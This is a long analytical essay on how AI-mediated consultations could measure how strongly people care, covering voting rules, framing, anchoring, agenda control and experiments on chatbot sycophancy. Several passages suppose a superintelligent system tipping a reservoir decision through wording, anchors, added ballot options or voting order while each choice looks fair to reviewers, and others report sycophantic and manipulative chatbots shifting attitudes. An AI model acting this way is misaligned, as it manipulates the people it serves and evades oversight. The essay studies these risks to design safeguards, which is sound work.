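*Quadratic voting in the wild* (Quarfoot, von Kohorn and colleagues, 2017) compared quadratic voting with Likert scales, which ask people to choose an answer such as "somewhat in favour" or "strongly against". The study randomly assigned registered American voters to one of three groups and asked for their views on ten policies. One group of 1,095 used a Likert scale, another of 1,048 had 100 credits to spend on quadratic votes, and a third of 1,055 did both. Of those who did both, 13.1% gave the strongest possible answer on at least eight policies on the Likert scale, but only 7.2% cast three or more votes on at least eight policies under quadratic voting. People using quadratic voting also revised their answers about five times on average, compared with once for Likert.

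The researchers then asked which issues people wanted more information about so that they could take action. Among those strongly in favour of a policy, almost the same share asked under both methods, 42.3% for Likert and 42.8% for quadratic voting. Quadratic voting had the advantage of dividing this group more finely. People who had cast four or more votes were more likely to ask than people who had cast three, while the Likert scale grouped them together. But asking for information is a weak test of caring, and some respondents may have cast single votes on issues they were neutral about to use up leftover credits.

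Cavaillé and colleagues used tougher tests in their survey of 3,551 Americans. They invited respondents to give part of a possible $100 lottery prize to groups campaigning on gun control or immigration. Four months later, they let some of them write to senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and take money from a fellow participant whose donations they disliked. Quadratic votes predicted donations better than Likert answers did. For the later tasks, the estimated relationship with behaviour was at least twice as strong for quadratic votes as for Likert answers, but the smaller sample made these estimates less precise.

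Adding a question about how important each issue was to the respondent narrowed the gap with quadratic voting. In the later tasks, the researchers couldn't rule out that this simpler method worked just as well. Quadratic voting also had a higher dropout rate, 6% compared with 1% for the other methods. Its answers were finer but noisier, possibly because the same budget was too small for some respondents and too large for others.

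Quadratic voting's advantage over Likert surveys may depend on combining a budget with rising prices. In preliminary results from a further experiment, Crowd Dynamics Lab (2022) found no significant advantage when it kept the budget but charged the same price for every vote, or when it kept the quadratic price but removed the budget.

Better measurement doesn't necessarily lead to different decisions. In *Does Quadratic Voting for Survey Research Improve Policy-Making and Decision Outcomes?*, Bassetti, Chen and Dias ran a small pilot in Brisbane that gave city councillors residents' views from either quadratic voting or Likert surveys. The councillors' votes followed residents' preferences about equally closely, with slopes of 0.74 for quadratic voting and 0.71 for Likert. With so few councillors, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference.

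On balance, quadratic voting seems to measure intensity better than a plain rating scale. But the main test in these surveys is whether people who report caring more also do more, and people could pass it even if a system had just stirred up their feelings. For example, a resident who has read an alarming briefing may buy more votes and also donate more.

### Storable votes and fixed budgets

Storable votes are a simpler way to make people choose. Voters receive a fixed number of votes for several referenda and decide how many to use on each. In Casella and Gelman's version, each person has one regular vote on every referendum and one bonus vote to add to any of them. Suppose all forty opponents of the reservoir use their bonus votes on it and the sixty supporters use theirs elsewhere. The opponents then win by 80 votes to 60, and the valley is saved.

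To reverse this, 21 supporters have to move their bonus votes to the reservoir. Raising the intensity of all sixty from 2 to 2.67 might move no bonus votes, because a supporter moves hers only if the reservoir becomes the issue she cares about most. It might move many if the reservoir was already a close second for many supporters. No supporter can cast more than two votes on the reservoir, however strongly the system makes her feel. Storable votes therefore limit the effect of extreme feelings, but can be very sensitive to small changes in people's priorities.

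Relative utilitarianism normalises each person's scale instead of rationing votes. It sets everyone's worst outcome at 0 and their best at 1, then adds up the results. This turns a single choice between two options into a head count, but when there are several questions, it preserves differences in how much a person cares about each. *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences* (Casella and Sanchez, 2020) notes that relative utilitarianism is vulnerable to misreporting and that a common budget partly solves this.

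They also show how a budget normalises intensities under quadratic voting. If a voter has one unit of credit to divide among several issues, and thinks an extra vote is equally likely to matter on each, the votes she casts on an issue are

votes = intensity on that issue ÷ √(sum of the squares of her intensities on all issues)

If the system doubles how much she cares about everything, the top and bottom of this fraction both double and her votes don't change. A budget therefore fully protects against a uniform increase in intensity. But it also treats a person who cares deeply about many things the same as one who cares mildly about all of them, so it loses some of the differences in intensity that weighting was supposed to capture.

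A budget offers no such protection if the system shifts concern from one issue to another. Suppose residents are also voting on a hospital. Each supporter of the reservoir cares about it at 2 and about the hospital at 4, while each opponent cares about the reservoir at 4 and the hospital at 2. Each supporter then casts 2 ÷ √20 = 0.45 votes on the reservoir and each opponent casts 0.89, so the valley is saved by about 36 votes to 27. The system could reverse the result by raising supporters' concern about the reservoir, but it would have to raise it to nearly 3, slightly higher than under the raw sum. It could also reassure supporters about the hospital. Once their concern about the hospital falls below 2.7, they put enough of their credits into the reservoir for flooding to win. This changes no one's feelings about the valley, so checking what the system told people about the valley would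 not reveal it.

Casella and Sanchez tried both kinds of voting on real issues. In 2016 they recruited 647 Californians online, asked for their views on four proposed ballot measures, and had them divide 100 points among the measures by importance. Half then received a bonus vote. The others used a simplified form of quadratic voting, in which they chose among four votes of weight 1, three of weight 1.2, two of weight 1.5 and one of weight 2. Both systems gave the same four results as majority voting.

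Among people using quadratic votes, a measure on reporting undocumented immigrants narrowly lost, by 136 people to 130 in a head count and by 124.6 to 124.4 in weighted votes. Four people would have had to change sides to reverse the head count, but a single supporter could have reversed the weighted result by casting one vote of weight 2 on this measure instead of four votes of weight 1.

The researchers simulated 10,000 electorates from each group's answers, under several assumptions about how people use their votes. A minority won at least one measure in 35% of simulations with storable votes and 30% with quadratic voting. Judged by the points, both systems gave slightly better average results than majority rule, but the differences weren't statistically significant. When a minority did win something, the overall result was worse than under majority rule in 11% of simulations with storable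 votes and 31% with quadratic voting. So both systems sometimes let the wrong minority win, even when no one is trying to influence the vote.

### The trade-off between protecting minorities and resisting influence

A change in intensity can affect the result under any voting rule that takes intensity into account. Suppose 60 residents support a proposal, 40 oppose it, and none of them ever change sides. If a rule lets the 40 win when they care much more than the 60, and lose when they don't, there must be some point in between at which a change in intensity alone reverses the result. Anyone who can move people's intensities across that point can choose the winner. The same is true of every rule that lets a minority win only because it cares more.

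A designer might still hope that a rule between the head count and the raw sum would protect minorities while being much harder to exploit. One family of these rules raises each person's intensity to a fixed power before adding. A power of 0 gives a head count, 1 gives the raw sum, and larger powers favour the people with the most intense preferences. Charging people for votes can produce the same results. For example, a price that rises with the cube of the number of votes bought corresponds to a power of 0.5. Eguia and Xefteris (2021), in *Implementation by Vote-Buying Mechanisms*, prove that in large societies a broad class of vote-buying rules forms a family with a single adjustable setting, which determines how much the strength of support counts relative to the number of supporters.

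The table gives the results for the reservoir, with intensities limited to 10.

| Power | Supporters v opponents | Average supporters must exceed for flooding to win | Supporters to raise to 10 for flooding to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (head count) | 60 v 40 | already winning | none |
| 0.5 | 85 v 80 | already winning | none |
| 0.75 | 101 v 113 | 2.33 | 4 |
| 1 (raw sum) | 120 v 160 | 2.67 | 6 |
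| 2 | 240 v 640 | 3.27 | 5 |

A power of 0.75 still protects the minority, but makes their victory easier to overturn than the raw sum does, by either a broad or a targeted campaign. Compared with the raw sum, a power of 2 makes the broad campaign harder and the targeted one easier. In this example, a targeted campaign never needs to reach more than six supporters, whatever the power. At a power of 0.5, flooding wins, and a system that wanted to save the valley would only have to raise the opponents' intensity from 4 to just over 4.5. Intermediate rules move the tipping point, and so change which side can cheat more easily.

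Requiring a margin has a similar effect. Suppose a minority can overrule the majority only if its total is at least a quarter larger. The opponents would then need 150 to beat the supporters' 120, so their 160 is still enough. A system working for a minority would have to do more to win, while one working for the majority would have to do less. Raising the supporters' intensity to just over 2.13 would be enough to flood the valley.

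Ballots can also record intensity less precisely. In *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities*, Abbaszadeh, Ansarifar and colleagues (2026) study ballots on which people rank the options and mark which of their preferences are strong. They represent people and options as points in space, where people prefer closer options. A preference for one option over the next is strong if the first is closer by at least a set ratio. They judge a voting rule by its distortion, which is the largest possible ratio of people's total distance from the winner to their total distance from the best option.

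If voters only rank the options, no rule that avoids chance can guarantee a distortion below 3. Abbaszadeh and colleagues design a rule that does better if voters also mark every strong preference, especially when those preferences come near the top of their rankings. If marking is voluntary, the best guarantee is 3 again, because voters might mark nothing. Even if marking is compulsory, their lower bound for two options on a line implies that no rule can guarantee a distortion below about 1.83, whatever ratio defines a strong preference.

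Marks of this kind would make many small changes in intensity harmless. If a strong preference counted double, and only the opponents' preferences were strong, the valley would be saved by 80 to 60, and 21 supporters would have to cross the threshold for a strong preference to reverse the result. A system could still find the supporters closest to the threshold and push them over it. Compulsory marking wouldn't prevent this, because those supporters would then have strong preferences and would be right to mark them as strong.

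## How questions and menus change measured intensity

The calculations for the voting rules assumed that a supporter of the reservoir has an intensity of 2 before anyone asks her. Psychologists who study decisions have found that people often have no such number ready and work one out when asked, and that the way of asking affects the answer. A system that consults people may therefore help produce the intensities it counts, even if it tells them nothing about the valley.

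### Preferences that form during questioning

The psychologist Paul Slovic reviews the experiments behind this finding in *The Construction of Preference*. Many of them test procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should produce the same ranking of the options. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested it on gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, using chips worth 25 cents each. One bet offered an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth 9 chips on average.

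When the gamblers chose between the bets, they picked each about equally often. When they named the lowest price they would accept for each bet, about 88% put a higher price on the one with the big prize. Even among those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% priced the other one higher. Slovic's explanation is that people pay more attention to the amounts they could win when a question is about money, and to their chances of winning when they make a choice. In a later experiment, these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were goods such as cinema passes and restaurant dinners instead of money.

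The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding. They offered special incentives and had economists run the study in case participants behaved oddly around psychologists, but the reversals persisted. Other researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Residents deciding about the valley would have none of these, since they would decide once and never learn that a different question would have produced a different answer.

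Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires. One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them". Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences fits the third umpire best. He and Lichtenstein later edited *The construction of preference* (2006), which raises the question of what it means for preferences to exist if different procedures put them in different orders. Slovic applies this view mainly to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgical treatments and environments. Even a resident who has always wanted to keep her house may well be making up her rating of 4 on the spot.

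### Ratings, prices and choices

Residents could show how strongly they feel by rating their feelings on a scale, saying what they would pay to get their way, or saying what they would accept as compensation for not getting it. They could also choose between bundles, such as a saved valley with higher water bills and a flooded one with lower bills, which would show what they would give up.

Ratings are the easiest to collect, but they aren't just prices on a different scale. In Slovic and Lichtenstein's early experiments, people's ratings of a gamble depended mainly on the chances of winning and losing, while the prices they put on it depended mainly on the amounts they could win or lose. If residents treat the reservoir the same way, their ratings might depend mostly on how likely a drought is, and their prices on how much a drought would cost them.

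Choices between bundles are also biased, because people tend to pick the option that does better on whatever matters most to them. Slovic describes a study of two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. Of the people who chose between them, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in the figure that would make the two equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4% would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

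In another experiment, people compared cleaner air with a better computer. They tended to choose the cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their preference in this way. The researchers suggested that choosing makes people look for good reasons, and the reasons for wanting clean air are nobler, while pricing makes them think of what things cost in shops. If people treat an unspoilt valley like clean air and piped water like a computer, asking them to choose would favour the reservoir's opponents, and asking them for prices would favour its supporters.

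Measured intensity also depends on whether people are asked what they would pay or what they would accept, because they usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Tunçel and Hammitt (2014), in *A New Meta-analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity*, combined many studies and found that the amount people would accept was on average a little over three times what they would pay. The gap was smaller for lotteries than for other goods. Part of it arises because people can't pay more than they have but can demand as much as they like. The gap can decide the result. Suppose every resident would pay $200 to get their way. The sixty supporters then outbid the forty opponents by $12,000 to $8,000. If the opponents are instead asked what they would accept to lose the valley, and they ask for three times as much, their total is $24,000 and the valley is saved. Which question is appropriate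 depends on whether the residents already have a right to the valley as it is, and measuring their feelings can't settle that.

### Framing

Two descriptions of the same facts can lead people to different choices. In the best-known example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told people that a disease was expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group saw the same programmes described in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die.

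Later studies have found the effect repeatedly, though it is usually smaller. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of framing in risky choices found an average difference between groups of 0.31 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analytic Re-appraisal of the Framing Effect* (Steiger and Kühberger, 2018) reanalysed the same data with a method that corrects for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and raised the estimate to 0.52. With a difference that large, the average person in one group would be at about the 70th percentile of the other. The size of the effect also varies a good deal with the details of the problem.

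Some critics doubt that the two descriptions mean the same thing, since a reader may take "200 people will be saved" to mean that at least 200 will be. That may make the respondents more reasonable, but the problem remains for a system that consults people. The system could truthfully tell residents either that the reservoir would secure water for two-thirds of the farms in a drought or that a third of the farms would still run dry. Checking either sentence for accuracy would not show whether the system had chosen it for its effect.

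### Anchoring

Anchoring, in which an irrelevant number can change how much people say they would pay for something, bears most directly on intensity. *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported an experiment with 55 business students. The researchers showed them six products, such as wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and asked whether they would buy each one for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. They could end up buying one of the products with their own money, under rules that gave them reason to answer honestly.

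The fifth of students with the highest social security numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while the fifth with the lowest offered $16. Across the six products, the top fifth offered about 2.2 to 3.5 times as much as the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball. The students ranked products consistently even though the strength of their preferences, measured in dollars, was largely arbitrary.

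Ariely and colleagues found the same pattern with an experience that people had just had, so unfamiliarity with the products can't be the whole explanation. They played 132 people an unpleasant noise, asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents, and then asked how much they would need to be paid to hear it for different lengths of time. The average price was about 40 cents after the 10-cent anchor and 60 cents after the 50-cent anchor, and the gap didn't narrow over nine rounds. In a version with auctions, bids became more alike within each group of bidders, but the level they settled around depended on the anchor.

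In another experiment, the noises were ten times as long and the anchors came from the first three digits of people's social security numbers. People with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average to listen, and those with low numbers $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, the anchor made no difference. So a ranking would have been a safer guide than a price to how much they minded the noise.

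The first anchor also mattered more than later ones. Ariely and colleagues gave 44 students three similar noises with anchors of 10, 50 and 90 cents, in rising or falling order. By the third noise everyone had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started with 90 cents demanded 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started with 10. If this carries over to public decisions, whoever first asks people about a new issue has an advantage over those who ask later.

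In the reservoir example, showing everyone the same anchor might do little harm. If it raised both sides' intensities by the same proportion, the same side would still win. Showing supporters high numbers and opponents low ones is more dangerous. The raw sum would favor flooding the valley if supporters' intensities rose by just over a third relative to opponents', and the anchors in the original experiment had several times that effect on what people would pay.

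### What later studies of anchoring found

Several economists have questioned these results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries (*On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*). Maniadis, Tufano and List reported new evidence against some of the original findings (*One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, 2013). They also showed mathematically why surprising first results are often false positives, and why a few independent replications greatly increase the chance that a finding is true.

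Later replications suggest that the effect is real but smaller than the original experiment indicated. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, repeated the experiment with several procedural changes and combined their results with earlier ones. The average correlation between the anchor and what people would pay was 0.27, and each extra dollar in the anchor raised their offers by about 23 cents. Only the study by Fudenberg and colleagues found an effect close to zero. Anchors worked better when they covered a range of plausible prices, which may partly explain that result. None of the procedural differences that Yoon and colleagues tested, such as recruiting people by email instead of in class, explained why that study differed from the others.

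Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, found almost the same average correlation, 0.267, in 53 studies of what people would pay or accept. This means that anchors account for only about 7% of the variation in people's answers. But the results differed greatly between studies, with a correlation of 0.205 for random numbers and 0.415 for numbers with some apparent relevance, such as a price that another person had supposedly paid. The higher figure is probably the better guide for a system consulting people about a reservoir, because it would be more likely to mention what a neighbouring town paid for its dam than a random number.

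Having money at stake may not reduce the effect of anchors. Li and colleagues found a correlation of 0.307 in studies without financial incentives and 0.163 in those where every participant made at least one decision with real consequences, but the difference was no longer clear once they allowed for other features of the studies. Findings on judgements of all kinds are mixed too. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which combines 2,601 results and finds a large effect overall, reports smaller or no effects where people had incentives or the numbers were random. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* varied these conditions in an experiment with 1,968 people and found that incentives made little difference. This is better evidence about incentives, because it doesn't rely on comparing studies that may differ in many other ways. The experiment also found that measures designed to counteract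 the bias reduced it, and that people who thought they knew more about the subject were less affected.

Even the smaller effects could be large enough to decide whether the valley is flooded. In one of Yoon and colleagues' experiments, people whose anchors were in the highest fifth offered between 1.26 and 2.2 times as much as those whose anchors were in the lowest fifth, depending on the product. The ratio was above the 1.33 needed to flood the valley for five of the six products. But these were consumer goods, such as keyboards, and people may hold firmer views about their homes.

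The effects of making a decision may also fade quickly. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences changed while they were deciding, but the changes had disappeared a week later in one experiment and within 15 minutes in a second. So asking people again after a week might show that a question had temporarily strengthened their feelings, but this would help little if the system had already counted their first answers and started to build the dam.

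### Adding an option to the menu

A system can also change measured intensities without changing how anyone feels, by changing the set of options. Relative utilitarianism, for example, scores each person's worst option at 0 and best at 1. Suppose 60 people prefer X to Y and 40 prefer Y to X. With only those two options, each person's favourite scores 1 and the other scores 0, so X wins by 60 to 40.

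Now add a third option, Z. On a fuller scale, the 60 value X, Y and Z at 10, 8 and 0, and the 40 value them at 0, 10 and 5. After rescaling, each of the 60 gives X a score of 1, Y 0.8 and Z 0, while each of the 40 gives X 0, Y 1 and Z 0.5. The totals are:

- X: 60 × 1 + 40 × 0 = 60
- Y: 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 1 = 88
- Z: 60 × 0 + 40 × 0.5 = 20

Y now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about X or Y and almost nobody wants Z. The rule violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective ranking of X and Y to depend only on how people compare those two. Adding Z changed the result because the 60 dislike it so much that the gap between X and Y now takes up only a fifth of their scale instead of all of it. The 40 put Z between the other two, so the gap between X and Y still takes up their whole scale.

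Adding an option can make measured intensity more accurate. Without rescaling, Y would beat X by 880 to 600 with or without Z, so here the longer menu better reflected how strongly people felt. Whether it does so depends on who hates the new option. In the reservoir example, suppose someone proposes a waste dump for the valley. If a resident ranks the dump last, it becomes the bottom of her scale, and her preference about flooding returns to its original size, 0.2 for a supporter and 0.4 for an opponent. If she ranks the dump between the other two options, her preference still takes up the whole scale and counts as 1.

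| Who hates the dump | Points for flooding over saving | Points for saving over flooding | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dump on the menu | 60 | 40 | Flooding |
| Supporters only | 12 | 40 | Saving |
| Opponents only | 60 | 16 | Flooding |
| Everyone | 12 | 16 | Saving |

Adding an option that everyone hates makes the count more accurate because it gives both sides a common point of comparison, but adding one that only one side hates reduces that side's influence. A system that knew residents well enough could therefore pick the winner by choosing which hopeless proposal to include. Measuring everyone on a fixed scale would prevent this, as long as its end points meant the same thing to everyone, whatever was on the ballot.

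### Adding an issue to the ballot

Vote budgets have a similar weakness. Under quadratic voting, where v votes take v² credits, a resident who has 100 credits and can vote only on the reservoir casts 10 votes. The sixty supporters cast 600 votes and the forty opponents 400, so the valley is flooded. If the system adds another issue that supporters care about more, such as closing the local hospital, they may spend 75 credits on that and keep 25 for the reservoir. Each supporter then casts only 5 votes on the reservoir, for a total of 300. If the opponents don't care about the hospital, they still cast 400 votes and win.

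Supporters lose the reservoir vote once each has fewer than about 44 credits left to spend on it. A voter who casts votes in proportion to how much she cares about each issue would reach that point if the hospital mattered about 12% more to her than the reservoir. The system can therefore move people's votes just by putting the hospital on the same ballot, whereas earlier it had to change how they felt about the hospital.

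Giving people a separate budget for each issue would stop one issue from taking votes away from another. But then everyone could spend all 100 credits on every issue, and each result would be a head count. A shared budget can measure how strongly people care because it makes them compare issues, but this also gives power to whoever chooses the issues.

### Choosing the order of votes

Even head counts can be influenced if people vote on options two at a time. Suppose the residents are choosing between a large dam, a small dam and no dam. Thirty-five want as much water as possible, so they prefer the large dam, then the small one, then none. Thirty-three prefer the small dam, then none, then the large one. The other thirty-two prefer no dam, but if the valley must be flooded, they want it to provide plenty of water, so they prefer the large dam to the small one.

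Residents prefer the large dam to the small one by 67 to 33, the small dam to none by 68 to 32, and no dam to the large one by 65 to 35. These preferences form a cycle, so if residents vote on two options first and then compare the winner with the third, the third will win. Someone who wants to save the valley can have them choose between the two dams first, and then between the large dam and none.

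Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting Models and Some Implications for Agenda Control*, proved a far more general result about decisions with at least two dimensions, such as the height of a dam and the compensation for residents, where people prefer options closer to their own ideal. Unless there is an option that no other can beat, which is rare in such decisions, a series of majority votes can lead from any starting point to any other. Whoever sets the agenda could even lead voters to an option they all like less than the starting point.

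William Riker, in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), concluded that we can't treat the result of a vote as the will of the people, because a different menu of options, or a different order of voting on them, might have given another result. One of his examples was a 1956 US House bill to fund school buildings. Members amended it to deny money to segregated schools, and the amended bill failed. Riker argued that some opponents of the bill had supported the amendment in order to defeat the bill. Gerry Mackie, in *Democracy Defended* (2003), argued that the evidence for voting cycles in Riker's examples is weak.

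McKelvey's result also relies on strong assumptions. The agenda setter must know everyone's preferences, have sole control over what people vote on, and be able to hold as many votes as needed. Voters must choose the option they prefer at every step without thinking ahead. In the dam example, the 35 who want a large dam could foresee that it would lose to no dam in the final vote. They could support the small dam in the first vote instead, and it would go on to win. An agenda setter who expected this could still save the valley by having residents choose between the small dam and no dam first. With many options, though, voters who think ahead greatly limit which outcomes an agenda setter can bring about.

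These assumptions are less far-fetched for a superintelligence than for a committee chair. It might predict everyone's preferences quite accurately, and residents might struggle to see where a long series of questions was leading. Intensity-weighted deference offers some protection. If the system adds up fixed intensities for all the options on a single scale, one option has the highest total and the order of voting doesn't matter. But if it asks people again about each pair and rescales their answers, each vote becomes a head count and the majority preferences form a circle again.

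### Whether a neutral question or menu exists

Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that no way of asking people what they want is neutral. They describe asking as an intervention in how preferences form, and argue that any system that structures how people interact makes some actions easier than others. Much of the evidence supports them. Someone has to decide whether to ask residents what they would pay or what they would accept, and whether to put the hospital on the same ballot. Leaving a number out of a question avoids an anchor, but the question still needs some wording, which can also affect the answer.

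One response is to stop looking for the preferences people had before the question. Robin Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this for surveys that put a money value on the environment. They wanted survey designers to see themselves as architects who help people build a defensible statement of their values, not as archaeologists who uncover one. In their method, people consider the aspects of a decision separately before combining them. Slovic also describes a more worried response from the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who wrote about doctors. MacLean argued that if the way a doctor presents the options helps create the patient's preferences, she should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rule for how.

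Whoever designs a consultation has a great deal of discretion, and a superintelligence could use it without doing anything that looked unfair. Suppose it chose four details, such as the wording and the order of the arguments, and each choice raised supporters' intensities by 8% relative to opponents'. Together the choices would raise them by about 36%, which would be enough to tip the decision toward flooding the valley. Someone who reviewed the four choices separately might reasonably approve them all.

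Every question has some influence, but some are worse than others, and the system isn't free to ask whichever one it likes. Sometimes people's views are firm enough that the wording makes little difference. When they aren't, the system could describe the choice in terms of both gains and losses and give people a chance to reconcile their answers. Or it could assign wordings at random, so that supporters and opponents are equally likely to see each one. Random assignment stops the system from giving each person the wording most likely to move them in the direction it wants. However, someone still has to choose which wordings to include, and averaging the answers to several slanted questions doesn't necessarily give a neutral result.

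A stricter rule would be to act on intensities only if the same option wins under every wording and menu that both sides accept as fair. Many decisions would pass this test, because one side cares so much more that the difference would show up under any reasonable question. The reservoir decision probably wouldn't, since a shift of a third is enough to change the result. In that case, the residents may have no definite collective preference for the system to find, and the designers would need another way to decide whether to flood the valley.

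## How persuasion changes how strongly people care

A system that asks people about the reservoir would probably also answer their questions and perhaps argue with them. Since 2025, researchers have run large experiments on how conversations with chatbots change people's attitudes. Few of these researchers set out to measure intensity, so we need to know what they measured instead before applying their results to a weighted count.

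### What the experiments measure

The experiments use several measures that are easy to confuse with intensity or with each other. In a survey about the reservoir, they might look like this:

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Direction | Should the council flood the valley? |
| Extremity | How much do you agree, from 0 to 100, that the council should flood it? |
| Certainty | How sure are you of your opinion? |
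| Importance | How much does this issue matter to you compared with others? |
| Money given | How much of your own money will you give to the campaign? |

Extremity is the distance between a person's answer and the middle of the scale. When there are only two options, it is close to intensity, because the middle is the point at which someone doesn't mind which option wins. When there are many options, a person with a more extreme opinion can care less than someone with a moderate one. For example, one resident may want a 90-metre dam but hardly mind getting a 40-metre one, while her neighbour wants exactly 40 metres and would fight for it.

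Certainty can affect intensity, but the two are different. A supporter who becomes sure that the reservoir would prevent a drought may want it more, but she could also become sure that it would make little difference to her. Importance differs from intensity too, because it describes how much the issue matters to someone, not how strongly she prefers one option to the other. A resident might consider the reservoir the most important decision of her life and still be almost evenly torn. If the system weighted her by importance, it would count a slight preference as a very strong one.

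Giving money is the best evidence in the table of how strongly people care, since it involves a sacrifice. But it depends on how much money people have and on what they think a donation would achieve. Giving everyone the same fixed budget of votes would address differences in wealth, but none of the experiments described here asked people to divide such a budget among several issues after talking to a biased chatbot.

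### Chatbots that agree with people

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user, and training on users' approval can encourage it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people, on how sycophancy affects political attitudes. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 Americans in one of the experiments had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to affirm their views, some with a version instructed to question them, and some with a version given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

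Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that the agreeable chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable one lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group. The chatbot without special instructions didn't significantly raise extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

Another experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models, separated the effects of facts and approval. When the chatbots supplied facts, the agreeable ones left people with more extreme attitudes than the disagreeable ones did. When they offered only approval or disagreement, there was no such difference. Approval mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. So a system could strengthen people's feelings more by giving them one-sided facts than by complimenting them.

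These effects are too small for one conversation per person to change the reservoir decision. Suppose, as a rough conversion, that 10 points of extremity equal 1 point of intensity. If all sixty supporters talked to the agreeable chatbot and all forty opponents to the disagreeable one, the supporters would have about 136 points and the opponents 151. The opponents would still save the valley, but their lead would fall from 40 points to 15. A second conversation with the same effect would reverse the result. But Rathje and colleagues tested brief conversations, and we can't tell from their results whether the effects of several would add up.

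Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found larger effects on a different measure, how far people felt they were in the right during a personal conflict. In two of their experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes from an online forum whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the forum. In another, 800 people talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

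People who received the sycophantic replies felt more in the right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or try to repair the relationship, by about 28%, 21% and 10%. It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm or neutral, or whether people thought a human had written it. But sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. If that is true more generally, a system that people trusted to be impartial would influence them more than an obvious campaigner would.

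The experiments compared sycophantic replies with critical ones rather than with no advice, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people less sure of themselves. Feeling in the right is also closer to a belief than to a preference, although willingness to apologise does show something about what people were prepared to do.

A system that favoured one outcome might lead people away from their original view instead of agreeing with it. Sabour and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied this kind of influence on 233 people making financial or emotional decisions, measuring how their ratings of the options shifted. Such ratings come closer to measuring how strongly people care than a feeling of being in the right does. The researchers studied real people because simulated users lack the changing beliefs and emotions that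 affect how easily a person can be influenced. Reliance on simulated users was also the main weakness of Williams and colleagues' chatbot experiments.

### When advice brings people closer together

The best evidence against the idea that agreeable chatbots push people to extremes comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They asked about 1,500 Americans to make ten decisions each, drawn from 30 kinds, including how much money to share with a stranger, how much to invest, and how strongly to support a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

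The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. In an average conversation, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way the person was already leaning. Even so, it brought people's choices closer together. Those leaning towards a high answer came down by 0.11 standard deviations, and those leaning towards a low one went up by 0.10. Without a chatbot, the two groups' choices were about one standard deviation apart, so the conversations closed roughly a fifth of the gap. Of 249 experts who predicted the result, 82% thought the chatbot would drive people further apart.

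Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a chatbot instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning. The share of considerations supporting that leaning rose to 77%, and people's choices ended up about as far apart as without any advice. So sycophancy did push people apart, but with the ordinary chatbot something else outweighed it. The researchers suggest that people learned about considerations they had overlooked, which would more often count against their leaning than for it. In support of this, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

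As people's choices became more moderate, people also became more certain that they had chosen well, by 0.14 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer and 0.12 on the others. A system that measured how strongly people cared by their certainty would have concluded that they cared more after the conversation, while one that used their choices would have concluded that many cared less. The more sycophantic chatbot raised certainty even more, but seems to have improved accuracy less.

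These results conflict less with those of Rathje and colleagues than they seem to. In both studies, chatbots without special instructions did not push people further apart, and more sycophantic chatbots produced more extreme answers than less sycophantic ones. The studies differ on whether a very sycophantic chatbot leaves people more extreme than no advice. The answer may depend on the subject. People have already heard most of the arguments about gun control, so a chatbot can offer fewer new ones than it could about an unfamiliar investment. A proposed reservoir is probably somewhere in between.

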